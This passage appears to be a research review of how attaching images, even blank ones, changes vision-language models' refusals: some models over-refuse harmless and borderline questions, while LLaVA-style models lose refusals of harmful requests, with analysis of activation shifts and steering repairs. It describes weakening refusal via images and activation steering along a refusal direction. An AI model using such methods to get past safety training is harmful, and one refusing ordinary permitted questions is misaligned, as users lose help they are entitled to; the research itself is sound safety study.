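A related model, the Mistral-based version of LLaVA-1.6, may show another pattern. In *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) attached a plain white image to questions for this model. They report that it refused fewer harmless but sensitive questions and more harmful ones, which would mean it distinguished between them better. However, their evidence is a single chart from a pilot study, and elsewhere in the paper they describe protection against harmful requests as only comparable with and without the image.

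The way Xia and colleagues measure refusal in their main experiments could also produce such a result. They count a reply to a harmless question as a refusal if it contains refusal words, and a reply to a harmful question as a refusal if it has no harmful content. If the pilot used the same measures, a model that responded by describing the white image would appear to refuse fewer harmless questions and more harmful ones.

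### Colour, size and drawn content

Because a blank canvas is an unusual attachment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the borderline test with a line drawing of a rabbit. Claude's refusal rate rose from 10% without an image to 58% with the rabbit, close to the 64% with a canvas in the same run. GPT-4o mini refused at almost the same rate with either image. Flash-Lite refused 34% of the questions with the canvas and 63% with the rabbit.

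They then compared pairs of images that differed in one property. Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. In both Claude and Flash-Lite, three different pictures of typed captions, such as a description of a mountain landscape, averaged 23 to 25 points more refusals than a blank canvas of the same size, and so did three different drawings. The increase therefore doesn't depend on one particular image. The colour result is less certain, because a plain black square has no variants to test.

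GPT-4o mini's refusal rate, by contrast, stayed within 8 points across all the colours, sizes, shapes and drawn content in that sweep, although every image raised it by at least 25 points over text alone.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the size of a blank canvas affected refusals of harmless questions more than its colour did. A white canvas 256 pixels wide raised the refusal rate by 23 points, and one 1,536 pixels wide raised it by 36. Grey and black canvases gave similar results, with refusals rising at each of the four sizes tested.

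### Input length and mentions of an attachment

Larger canvases also give Qwen3-VL more tokens to process, so the model might refuse more just because the input is longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues padded the questions with a harmless filler sentence, repeated until the added text had about as many tokens as the image.

| Tokens added (approx.) | Refusals with filler text (%) | Refusals with blank canvas (%) |
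|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 54 |
| 64 | 47 | 73 |
| 260 | 50 | 76 |
| 2,310 | 54 | 86 |

The filler never raised refusals above the text-only rate, even at 2,310 tokens. Total length therefore does not explain the refusals, though the number of image tokens may still matter.

Another possibility is that Qwen3-VL reacts to any mention of an image. Zhang and colleagues wrote a system message that mentioned an image but was true whether or not one was attached. When both conditions included this message, adding the canvas still raised refusals from 59% to 79%, and no question went from refused to answered. The message alone raised refusals from 51% to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

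They also told the commercial models to disregard the image because it was a placeholder with no information about the request. Refusals fell from 64% to 52% in Claude and from 43% to 36% in GPT-4o mini, still far above the rates for text alone. Flash-Lite's drop from 34% to 28% could have been due to chance. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the canvas alone hadn't affected, the instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%.

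To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a series of system messages without attaching anything.

| System message | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Respond to the text of the request | 24 |
| The same, after a sentence calling "any file attached" an uninformative placeholder | 40 |
| The same, with "image" instead of "file" | 39 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 16-point rise in the third row to asserting that an attachment exists. That reading is a little strong, because "any file attached" leaves open whether there is one. The sentence may have affected the model just because it was a strange thing to include. Even a plain instruction to respond to the text added 10 points in the second row, so this model's refusals are sensitive to system messages that don't mention attachments.

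### Could an attachment be a reasonable warning sign?

Zhang and colleagues consider a more favourable explanation for the extra refusals. People may attach images more often when they ask about risky things, so it could make sense for a model to be stricter whenever an image is attached. The researchers don't have the data on real use needed to measure this, so they test a consequence of the idea instead. If the attachment itself is the warning sign, two images that reveal nothing about the request should have the same effect.

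Several models refuse harmless questions at different rates depending on whether the attached image is black or white, large or small, blank or drawn. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect reverses in some models and mostly persists when models are told to ignore the image. A similar effect appears in Gemini 2.5 Flash with no image attached. They conclude that the models have learned a shortcut instead of a sensible rule about risk.

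The test is convincing evidence against the simplest version of the favourable explanation, that only the presence of an image matters. A model could also have learned that some kinds of image are riskier than others. Published attacks often hide harmful requests in pictures of text, so extra caution about typed captions might be reasonable in general, even if it is mistaken when the caption is harmless. It's harder to see why a larger blank square should signal more danger. The reversal in LLaVA and Pixtral is weak evidence about whether Claude's caution is reasonable, because those models were trained differently.

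### Photographs

Zhang and colleagues did not test natural photographs, the images people are most likely to attach. They also used the same image for every question in a condition, so their results don't show how much the effect varies from image to image.

The 2026 study of safety neurons by Li and colleagues fills part of this gap. They gave ten open models harmless questions from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, after filtering out questions that models often declined. They asked each question with no image, with a white image, with random Gaussian noise, and with a random photograph from COCO. GPT-4o identified the unnecessary refusals, which are shown here as percentages.

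| Model | No image | Blank | Noise | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 | 15.3 | 18.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 2.7 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
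| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the first two figures are close to those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that refusals of neutral questions rose from 2% to 5%. Photographs had a larger effect than blank images in all ten models, so tests that use only blank images may underestimate how often an ordinary attachment leads to a refusal.

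These extra refusals may not come from safety training. A model that receives a history question with a photograph of a kitchen may reply that the image doesn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o could count that as an unnecessary refusal. Li and colleagues don't separate such replies from safety refusals. The questions were ordinary, so the effect of photographs on borderline questions, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest increases, is still unknown.

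## What changes inside the model when an image is added

Researchers can study how an image changes an open model's computation, which refusal rates don't measure, by comparing the model's activations with and without the image. Activations are the lists of numbers the model holds at each layer. Researchers usually record them at the last token of the input, because the model computes the first word of its reply from there.

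Three teams have examined how adding an image changes the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and all found a substantial change. Two of them disagree about how this affects the way the model handles harmful requests. One reports that the model stops recognising that the request is harmful, while the other reports that it still recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

### Measuring the shift

For a given request and layer, the image-induced shift is

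Δ*h* = *h*(image, text) − *h*(text)

Adding an image shifts LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal activations, and this shift can be written as a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Much of the shift may be unrelated to safety, because the model also has to store what the picture shows. To find the part that affects refusal, researchers choose a direction and calculate how far the shift goes along it, which is called a projection.

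An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how it works. Suppose the requests that a model refuses have an average activation of (1, 1), and those it answers have an average of (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by that length gives a direction of length 1, *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose one request has the activation (1, 2) as plain text and (6, 2) with a white square. Then

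Δ*h* = (6, 2) − (1, 2) = (5, 0)

projection = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

The white square has moved the request 3 units towards the answered requests. The part of the shift along *d* is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), and the remaining (3.2, −2.4) is at right angles to it. Dividing the projection by the length of the shift gives the cosine similarity, 3 / 5 = 0.6, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures only how closely two directions align.

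Another image might cause a shift of (4, −3). That shift is also 5 units long, but its projection is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. So an image can change an activation a lot without moving it towards the answered requests.

Cosine similarities that look small can still matter in a real model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.2 is far more than random directions would give. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes accidental similarities larger than they would be between random directions.

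Projections of this kind became popular because some directions control behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one in text models by taking the difference between their average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that direction from the activations largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The direction came from comparing harmful and harmless requests but also controlled refusal, so it is hard to tell from such an experiment whether it represents harm, refusal or some of both.

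### Even a blank image forms a separate cluster

Liu and colleagues recorded activations from the top layer of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V under their five conditions and plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Inputs with the original picture, a noisy picture or a blank image clustered together, well away from inputs with text alone or text and a caption. The separation was clearest on VLSafe.

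Liu and colleagues argue that the backbone learned to refuse while processing text, and that images push its activations out of the range where this training works. They describe the activation for a request with a picture as

*h*(image, text) = *h*\*(image, text) + α × [*h*(blank image, text) − *h*(text)]

Here *h*\* is an ideal activation that contains the picture's information without the side effect on safety, and α, between 0 and 1, is that effect's strength. The formula assumes that every image has roughly the same side effect as a blank one. This is plausible for LLaVA, where a blank image caused much of the refusal loss, but a plot of clusters can't confirm it.

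The clusters are not very surprising, because LLaVA receives 576 more tokens when a picture is attached. Harmless requests might well split into the same two groups. The plot is also harder to interpret because it shows the top layer, from which the model directly computes its first word. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused almost all the plain-text questions but answered more than half of those with images, so the clusters could partly reflect how the replies were about to begin. In that case, they would be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The clearer separation on VLSafe, where the refusal loss was also larger, fits either explanation.

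In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this separation in the tokens that enter the backbone. In the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other. This distance, known as the modality gap, was already there after the first stage of visual training and persisted through the second.

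Yang and colleagues then compared five models to see whether those with a larger gap were less safe. They measured the gap by comparing the average and spread of image and text tokens at every layer. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers was 0.71 for the finished models, and 0.78 when they measured the gap after the first training stage. With only five models, chance would produce correlations at least this strong about one time in six and one time in eight, even if the two were unrelated. The requests also came with photographs of the harmful subject, so the rates don't show how much a blank image weakens refusal. Better evidence comes from models the team retrained to have a smaller gap, which gave fewer harmful answers.

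A modality gap would help explain how a white square can affect a model, since its tokens may be just as unlike text as a photograph's. But the size of the gap can't fully explain weaker refusal, because a large shift in the model's internal representations may not move the model towards answering. Attaching a white square makes Qwen3-VL-8B refuse many more borderline questions rather than fewer.

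### The case that the model misreads harm

Zou and colleagues studied the direction of the shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They built a set of safe and unsafe inputs, each with a prompt and a related picture. They then made a text version of each input by replacing the picture with a caption, written by a vision-language model that had the prompt in front of it. From the text versions they calculated a safety direction,

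*s* = mean *h*(safe text) − mean *h*(unsafe text)

which points from unsafe to safe. The part of a shift *m* that lies along it is

[(*m* · *s*) / ‖*s*‖²] × *s*

where *m* · *s* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖*s*‖ is the length of *s*. With *m* = (5, 0) and *s* = (3, 4), this gives 15 / 25 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4), the same as in the example above. The baseline is different, however. For most of their comparisons, Zou and colleagues subtract the activation for the prompt with a caption, not for the prompt alone.

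They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results. If a probe can sort safe inputs from unsafe ones, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. These are the approximate accuracies at the middle layers:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 90 |
| Pictures and text | Pictures and text | 65 |
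| Text | Pictures and text | 60 |

The probe behind the last figure was much less accurate on unsafe inputs. It labelled about 70% of them as safe, while correctly labelling about 95% of the safe ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image makes a harmful request look safe to the model, an effect they call safety perception distortion.

The models' behaviour also varied with how closely the shift aligned with the safety direction. The average shift had a cosine similarity with that direction above 0.7 when the models answered a harmful input that included a picture, and below 0.2 when they refused.

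Zou and colleagues also attached a blank image to the harmful text versions without changing the words. The average shift again pointed partly towards safety, and some of the requests were answered. They infer that the distortion comes from the presence of an image rather than its content. The blank-image test is their most relevant experiment for explaining refusal loss because the harmful text is the same with and without the image.

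In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu and colleagues plotted LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for harmful and harmless queries, with and without a blank image. The activations for the two kinds of query were largely distinct when the model received only text, but became less distinct when the blank image was attached.

That plot is the most direct support for the misreading account with a blank image, but it isn't conclusive. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the two directions with the most variation, and much of that variation may come from whether an image is present. Harmful and harmless queries could still differ greatly along a direction the plot leaves out. A probe trained on the full activations would be a better test of whether they still distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones.

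### The case that the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse

Wei and colleagues object to the data behind the misreading account because much of it uses reworded prompts that show the harmful subject only in the picture. The model could be answering because of the new wording, or because the picture didn't make the harm clear.

They therefore kept the harmful words in the text. They sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer, and defined a direction from the first group to the second:

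*d* = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

Each μ is the average activation of a group. The part of the shift that they consider relevant to refusal is

projection = Δ*h* · *d*

Here Δ*h* is the activation with the image minus the activation for the same text alone. To compare layers, they divide the projection by the length of Δ*h*, which gives the cosine similarity.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, activations formed separate groups for harmless inputs, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests. In a PCA plot of layer 19, one axis separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the other separated refused requests from answered ones. Linear probes sorted the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B gave similar results. Wei and colleagues argue that the model doesn't represent the answered requests as harmless, because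 their activations lie apart from those of harmless inputs.

The projections also track behaviour. The cosine similarity tended to be above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. In the series where a harmful scene emerged from noise, the shift along *d* and the rate of harmful answers rose together, and pure noise gave the smallest shift. The direction doesn't seem to be specific to one dataset. Wei and colleagues calculated it separately for nine combinations of dataset and picture type, and every pair of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

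They also tested whether *d* affects behaviour. They took harmful requests that LLaVA had refused and shifted their activations along *d* by an amount typical of answered requests. LLaVA then gave harmful answers to about 80% of them, compared with 1.6% after an equally large shift in a random direction. This is good evidence that *d* influences refusal, but it doesn't show what *d* represents, because making a request look harmless to the model would also stop it from refusing.

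Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, for instance that an activity is illegal. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detected that the request was harmful.

### What each account predicts for a blank image

Neither team's main experiments used a blank image. Zou and colleagues mostly moved the harmful content into the picture, while Wei and colleagues mostly attached pictures of the harmful subject, its name in print, or both. Their accounts do make different predictions for a blank image attached to an unchanged harmful request:

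| What to measure | If the model misreads harm | If it recognises harm but doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of harm at the end of the input | weaker | about as strong |
| Signal of refusal | weaker | weaker |
| Warnings in harmful answers | less common | still common |

The drop in probe accuracy from 90% with text to 65% with pictures is weak evidence about blank images. With text, the probe could use a written description of the harmful subject, but with pictures that information had to pass through the image encoder and the connector. The lower accuracy might only mean that LLaVA understands a picture less well than a caption. A blank image removes nothing from the text, so a similar drop with blank images would be much stronger evidence.

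Newer models often recognise harm when asked about it, even when it is in the visuals. *V-DEAL* (2026) tested six models on 300 videos each and compared their descriptions of the harmful intent with a reference. Of the 1,800 responses, 1,619 matched at least partially. The matching rule was generous, and a model that recognises harm when asked about it may not use that knowledge to answer other questions. Still, the result makes it risky to generalise from LLaVA's trouble with pictures. It also fits Gou and colleagues' finding that pictures barely affected how well LLaVA labelled harmful replies.

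The blank-image test by Zou and colleagues avoids the problem of content moving from the text to the image, but its safety direction may not measure harm alone. Models normally refuse unsafe text and answer safe text, so a direction from unsafe to safe also points from refusing to answering. In the eight areas of MM-SafetyBench that the team used to study activations, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only about 22% of the harmful questions when they were given as plain text. A shift towards the "safe" side could therefore mean that the request looks less harmful to the model, or that the model is more likely to answer it.

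Another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that the direction partly measures willingness to answer. They added a prompt telling the model to check requests carefully and decline unsafe ones, which moved the activations of both safe and unsafe inputs towards the "unsafe" side. They interpret this as the model misjudging safe inputs. But the activations moved after the prompt told the model to be more ready to refuse, even though the harmless questions were no more harmful than before.

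Wei and colleagues' direction, *d*, has a similar weakness. Every request they used to calculate it was harmful, but the model may have represented some as more harmful than others. If it mainly answered the ones it represented as less harmful, then *d* points partly from "very harmful" to "less harmful". Measuring the angle between the two directions in the same model would show how much they overlap.

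### Moved together or mixed together

The claim that an image makes requests look safe can mean two things. The model's representations of harmful and harmless requests may become mixed together, so that the model can no longer distinguish them, or they may all shift in the same direction and stay as far apart as before.

Suppose harmful requests sit at −2 on a line and harmless ones at +2, and the model refuses anything below 0. A blank image adds 3 to both, moving them to +1 and +5. A probe trained on text would label both as safe, and the model would answer both. But the two groups are still 4 units apart, so a new probe with its boundary at 3 would separate them.

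In this situation both teams would be partly right, because the information about harm would survive but the model's old threshold would no longer work. Zhang and colleagues' refusal counts fit this better than mixing, since the canvas made LLaVA much more willing to answer but only slightly worse at telling harmful from harmless requests. The result from *VLM-GUARD* looks more like mixing, because the groups overlapped in the plot. Training one probe on text requests and another on the same requests with a blank image could settle the question. The groups have moved together if only the text probe fails on the blank-image inputs, and they have mixed if both probes fail.

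### Warnings are weak evidence of recognition

Wei and colleagues detected warnings inside harmful answers with a list of keywords that includes "illegal" and "unethical" alongside phrases such as "please note that" and "it is important to note". Those two phrases could appear in a recipe, so the count probably includes some answers without a real warning, which makes it weaker evidence that the model recognised the harm.

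A warning may also come too late to show what the model recognised before it started writing. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the model lists steps and ends by saying that the activity is illegal. By then it was also processing its own harmful answer, which could have prompted the warning even if the model had misread the request.

Something similar happens in text models. *HARC* (2026) measured signals of harmfulness and refusal at the prompt and during the reply. For two of the three attack methods it examined, both signals were strong during the reply, but by then the model was already committed to answering.

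Warnings may become less common with a blank image. In the phishing example from Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped its opening warning, though a single example can't show how often this happens. The misreading account predicts fewer warnings, but they could also become less common if the image suppressed cautious language along with refusals. Wei and colleagues counted answers to prompts with pictures related to the harmful subject, some with the harmful keyword printed in them, which may have encouraged the model to mention the danger. A fairer test would count real warnings in the first sentence of each harmful answer, with and without a blank image.

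### What clusters and probes cannot prove

The clean separation between harmless and harmful inputs may come from other differences between the datasets rather than from harm. Wei and colleagues took their 3,000 harmless inputs from LLaVA's own visual training data, which pairs questions with ordinary photographs. Their 7,290 harmful inputs came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, whose images contain generated pictures, printed keywords or both. A probe could separate the two groups by the style of the pictures, the wording of the questions or how familiar the material was to the model.

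The choice of sources does not guarantee this separation. Zou and colleagues also drew on LLaVA's training data and MM-SafetyBench, yet their probes reached only 65% with pictures. The written harmful words probably account for much of the difference between the two results. But a probe that detects harmful words might be detecting only the subject. In their study of safety neurons, Li and colleagues note that a probe trained on harmful and safe material may learn to spot a subject such as weapons rather than the mechanism that leads to refusal. Harmless questions on the same sensitive subjects, with the same kinds of pictures, would be a much better comparison group.

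The separation between refused and answered requests is even less surprising in the later layers. LLaVA tends to open refusals and answers with different words, and it computes the first word from the last layer's activation, so a probe on the later layers may only be predicting how the reply will start. Separation in the middle layers is more informative, but it could still partly reflect the subject of the request, because LLaVA answers requests about some subjects more often than others. With the harmful picture and keyword, it answered 92.0% of the HADES requests about violence and 76.7% of those about animal abuse.

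A model may contain information without using it. *SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on language models that vary how much computation each token receives, trained a probe to detect harmful prompts. At layer 16, the probe gave a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still had activations on the dangerous side of the boundary at layer 20 and led to harmful answers. This shows that a text model can recognize a harmful prompt without refusing it, which makes the account by Wei and colleagues plausible, but it doesn't show that a blank image has this effect in LLaVA.

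### Measuring harm and refusal separately

Text models also provide evidence for misreading. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreak prompts weakened the signal of harmfulness in most of the models it tested, and most strongly in Vicuna-13B. But the prompts that weakened it most didn't succeed most often, so a weaker signal can't fully explain the lost refusals. The study confirmed its harmfulness direction by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse them, but adding a refusal direction would have the same effect.

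*HARC* comes closer to separating the two. It found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, nearly at right angles at the layer where they differed most. Of the three attack methods, one weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, as in the account by Wei and colleagues. Another turned the harmfulness signal negative while the refusal signal was active, and the third weakened both. If written attacks can work in several ways on text models, there is no strong reason to expect one explanation to fit all images or all vision-language models.

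Applying this method to LLaVA with a blank image would test the dispute directly. Researchers should derive the harmfulness direction from examples that include harmful requests the model answers and harmless ones it refuses, so that it does not simply track refusal. They could then check which of the two signals the blank image weakens, and whether restoring it brings back the refusals.

Li and colleagues tested this another way, using single numbers in the activations, which they call neurons. They replaced one neuron's value at a time with its average over safe queries and checked whether the model became less likely to open its reply with a refusal. In each of ten newer models, they found between 48 and 130 neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text. Silencing all of them together lowered refusals of written harmful requests by 8 to 87 percentage points, averaged over eight conditions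 that included no image, a blank image and noise. In some models, this seems to have removed stock refusal phrases more than the decision to refuse.

Adding a blank image lowered these models' refusal rates by at most about 7 points, so the experiment doesn't explain LLaVA's much larger losses. It does suggest that models that keep refusing when an image is attached rely largely on the same neurons that produce their text-only refusals. Finding the equivalent neurons in LLaVA-1.5 would show whether a blank image makes them less active or they stay active and something later in the model overrides them.

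## Experiments that restore refusal, and what they imply about the cause

Several teams have tried to restore refusal, mostly to make models safer, but their experiments also test explanations of why images weaken it. If an image weakens refusal by shifting activations, reversing the shift should restore it. Adding refusals to the visual training data should help if the cause is that the data contained none.

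A drop in harmful compliance is by itself weak evidence that a repair has reversed the image's effect, because anything that makes a model refuse more often will produce the same drop. A repair that reversed only that effect would return harmful compliance to its text-only rate, but no lower, and would leave ordinary answers about images intact.

### Three corrections to the activations

Three methods change the activation at the last input token while the model runs, without any retraining.

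| Method | What it compares | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | the text with a blank image and the text alone | the whole difference |
| ShiftDC | the prompt with its picture and the prompt with a caption | the part of the difference along a safe–unsafe direction |
| JRS-Rem | the text with its picture and the text alone | the part of the difference along a refused–answered direction |

CMRM comes from Liu and colleagues, who rearranged their formula for an ideal activation:

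corrected *h* = *h*(image, text) + α × [*h*(text) − *h*(blank image, text)]

One version calculates the bracket separately for each request. A cheaper version uses a single direction for a whole dataset.

ShiftDC, by Zou and colleagues, removes less of the shift. It subtracts only the part that lies along their safety direction and leaves the rest. JRS-Rem, by Wei and colleagues, does the same with a direction that runs from harmful requests the model refused to harmful requests it answered. It acts only where the cosine similarity between the shift and that direction exceeds 0.2, which is rare for harmless inputs, and only while the model computes the first token of its reply.

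ShiftDC and JRS-Rem restore the activation's position along one direction to what it would have been without the image. If they work, they show more about the cause than CMRM does, because they isolate the part of the shift that weakens refusal.

### CMRM on its authors' own tests

The version that treats each request separately cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful compliance on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15% with the original pictures and from 56.87% to 1.24% with blank ones. The text-only baseline is 1.91%, so refusal appears almost fully restored.

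The blank-image result is less surprising than it seems. With α = 1 and a blank image as the input, the formula becomes

corrected *h* = *h*(blank image, text) + *h*(text) − *h*(blank image, text) = *h*(text)

The method restores the text-only activation, so the model should begin its reply as it would without an image. The image tokens remain in the input and can still affect later words, but they evidently don't undo a refusal that has begun.

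The algebra also predicts that harmful compliance with a corrected blank image should match the text-only baseline. The rates are in per cent.

| Model | VLSafe, text alone | VLSafe, corrected blank | JailbreakLLMs, text alone | JailbreakLLMs, corrected blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 1.24 | 12.73 | 4.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68 | 2.25 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 5.52 | 10.23 | 6.06 |

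On VLSafe, response rates after CMRM's correction are close to the text-only rates. On JailbreakLLMs, the corrected LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 11 of 264 prompts, compared with about 34 expected from its text-only rate. CMRM seems to have made the model refuse some prompts that it would have answered without an image.

One possible reason is that the corrections build up. Each layer passes its result to the next, so if the software adds the full correction at every layer, later layers correct an activation that earlier ones have already corrected. This could push the model well past the text-only state. Liu and colleagues don't describe their code in enough detail to tell whether it does this, and a different value of α could also be responsible.

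Their test of which layers to correct makes it less likely that their top-layer activation plots only reflect how the reply is about to begin. When they corrected only layers 5 to 24 of LLaVA's 32, using one direction for the whole dataset, harmful compliance on VLSafe was 16.94%, compared with 4.32% when they corrected all layers. Most of the repair therefore doesn't require correcting the last eight layers, which is good evidence that the shift helps cause the lost refusals and isn't just a by-product of them.

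### The same methods in a rival's comparison

Wei and colleagues tested all three corrections on LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with captioning, which replaces the picture with a description. Each picture was a generated image of the request's subject. The first three columns give harmful compliance in per cent. The other three give scores for ordinary ability, where higher is better.

| Repair | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
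|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 73.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| Captioning | 30.0 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

CMRM nearly eliminated harmful answers on VLSafe but reduced them by only 3.5 points on HADES. The images could explain part of the difference, since CMRM subtracts only the effect of a blank image, and HADES's pictures show the harmful subject while VLSafe's are harmless. But in Li, Guo and colleagues' tests with the HADES instructions, a blank image alone produced two thirds of the harmful pictures' effect, so CMRM should have removed far more than 3.5 points if it was working.

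The ability scores suggest that something went wrong with the method itself. MME has two yes-or-no questions about each image, one with each answer. Each of its 14 parts is worth up to 200 points, 100 for the percentage of questions answered correctly and 100 for the percentage of images with both answers correct. A model that ignored the questions and always said "yes" would score 50 points on each part, or 700 in total. The models corrected with CMRM scored about the same or lower, with 679.8 for LLaVA, 701.5 for ShareGPT4V and 639.7 for InternVL-Chat-19B.

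In Liu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score fell by about 2 points, compared with 19 in Wei and colleagues' tests. The two teams probably applied different corrections. Liu and colleagues' paper prints the last step of the method with the opposite sign to the derivation, and anyone who followed that step as printed would double the image's effect instead of removing it. Wei and colleagues may also have set α too high, which Liu and colleagues warn pushes activations out of the normal range and damages replies. Without both teams' code, it isn't possible to tell whether either happened, so the HADES result is poor evidence against the idea behind CMRM.

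Each team also has an interest in its own method doing well, and knows best how to tune it. Zou and colleagues found ShiftDC better than captioning on MM-SafetyBench's reworded questions with generated pictures and printed keywords. Harmful compliance was 43.6% with ShiftDC and 48.8% with captioning. Wei and colleagues found the reverse on the same kind of input, with 38.3% for ShiftDC and 26.8% for captioning. Wei and colleagues left out captioning's initial safety check and used different judges, but the reversal is still a reason not to put much weight on any of the rankings.

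### What a successful correction can prove

JRS-Rem has the best controls of the three. On HADES pictures with the harmful keyword printed alongside, removing the full component along the refused–answered direction cut LLaVA's harmful compliance from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing half of it gave 46.2%, and removing an equally large component along a random direction gave 84.2%. Directions from the other two datasets worked almost as well as the original, which came from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES samples. They gave 13.2% and 13.6%, which suggests that little of the improvement came from using HADES samples to find the direction.

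So the direction clearly affects refusal. It is harder to show that the image's shift along it made the model stop refusing, because pushing a model towards refusal will restore refusals whatever removed them. JRS-Rem is tied to the image because it subtracts only as much as the image added, so its rate should be close to the text-only baseline. Wei and colleagues don't report that baseline, but Li, Guo and colleagues measured 26% on the same instructions with another judge. If the true baseline is near that, JRS-Rem also restores more refusals than the image removed.

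JRS-Rem wasn't tested with blank images either, and it might do little for them. If a blank image shifts activations along the direction as little as pure noise did, the shift may often stay below the threshold of 0.2, and the method would then leave the activation unchanged.

*VLM-GUARD*, the other method from Qin Liu's team, does include a blank-image test. It removes and then adjusts the part of the activation along directions that separate harmful from harmless text. With a blank image, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 34% to 6%. But the text-only rate also fell, from 15% to 4%, so much of the improvement is a general increase in refusals.

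*VLM-GUARD* is meant to intervene only when the activation falls on the harmful side of a direction learned from text. If the check uses the activation with the image attached, as the formula suggests, then the method's success with a blank image implies that most harmful requests still fell on that side. That would count against the idea that a blank image stops the model from recognising harm. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the check also triggers on harmless requests, and if it triggers on nearly every request, the result isn't evidence that the model recognises harm.

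None of these teams tested harmless questions that sound dangerous. MM-Vet, ScienceQA and MME consist of ordinary questions about pictures, so a correction could leave those scores unchanged and still make a model refuse many reasonable requests on sensitive subjects.

### Putting refusals into the training data

VLGuard, a training set for vision-language models, contains about 2,000 refusals. Roughly half are for harmful questions about harmless images, a combination that LLaVA's visual training hardly includes. Liu and colleagues compared CMRM with VLGuard training. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with none of the 888 harmful VLSafe questions paired with a blank image when VLGuard was part of its visual training, and with one (0.11%) when the finished model was trained on VLGuard afterwards. ScienceQA scores stayed within about a point of the original model's.

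The two versions trained on VLGuard answered 0.76% and 2.65% of JailbreakLLMs prompts when a blank image was attached, far below the original model's text-only rate of 12.73%. VLGuard evidently teaches new refusals as well as restoring old ones. This result therefore shows that training can fix the problem, but it doesn't establish that a lack of refusals in the original training data caused it.

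To find out which part of the VLGuard training data restores refusal, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, changed it piece by piece. They replaced its images with unrelated ones, dropped the harmless questions, and cut every refusal down to one stock sentence. LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful compliance on MM-SafetyBench stayed below 0.2% after each change, compared with 96.37% before any VLGuard training.

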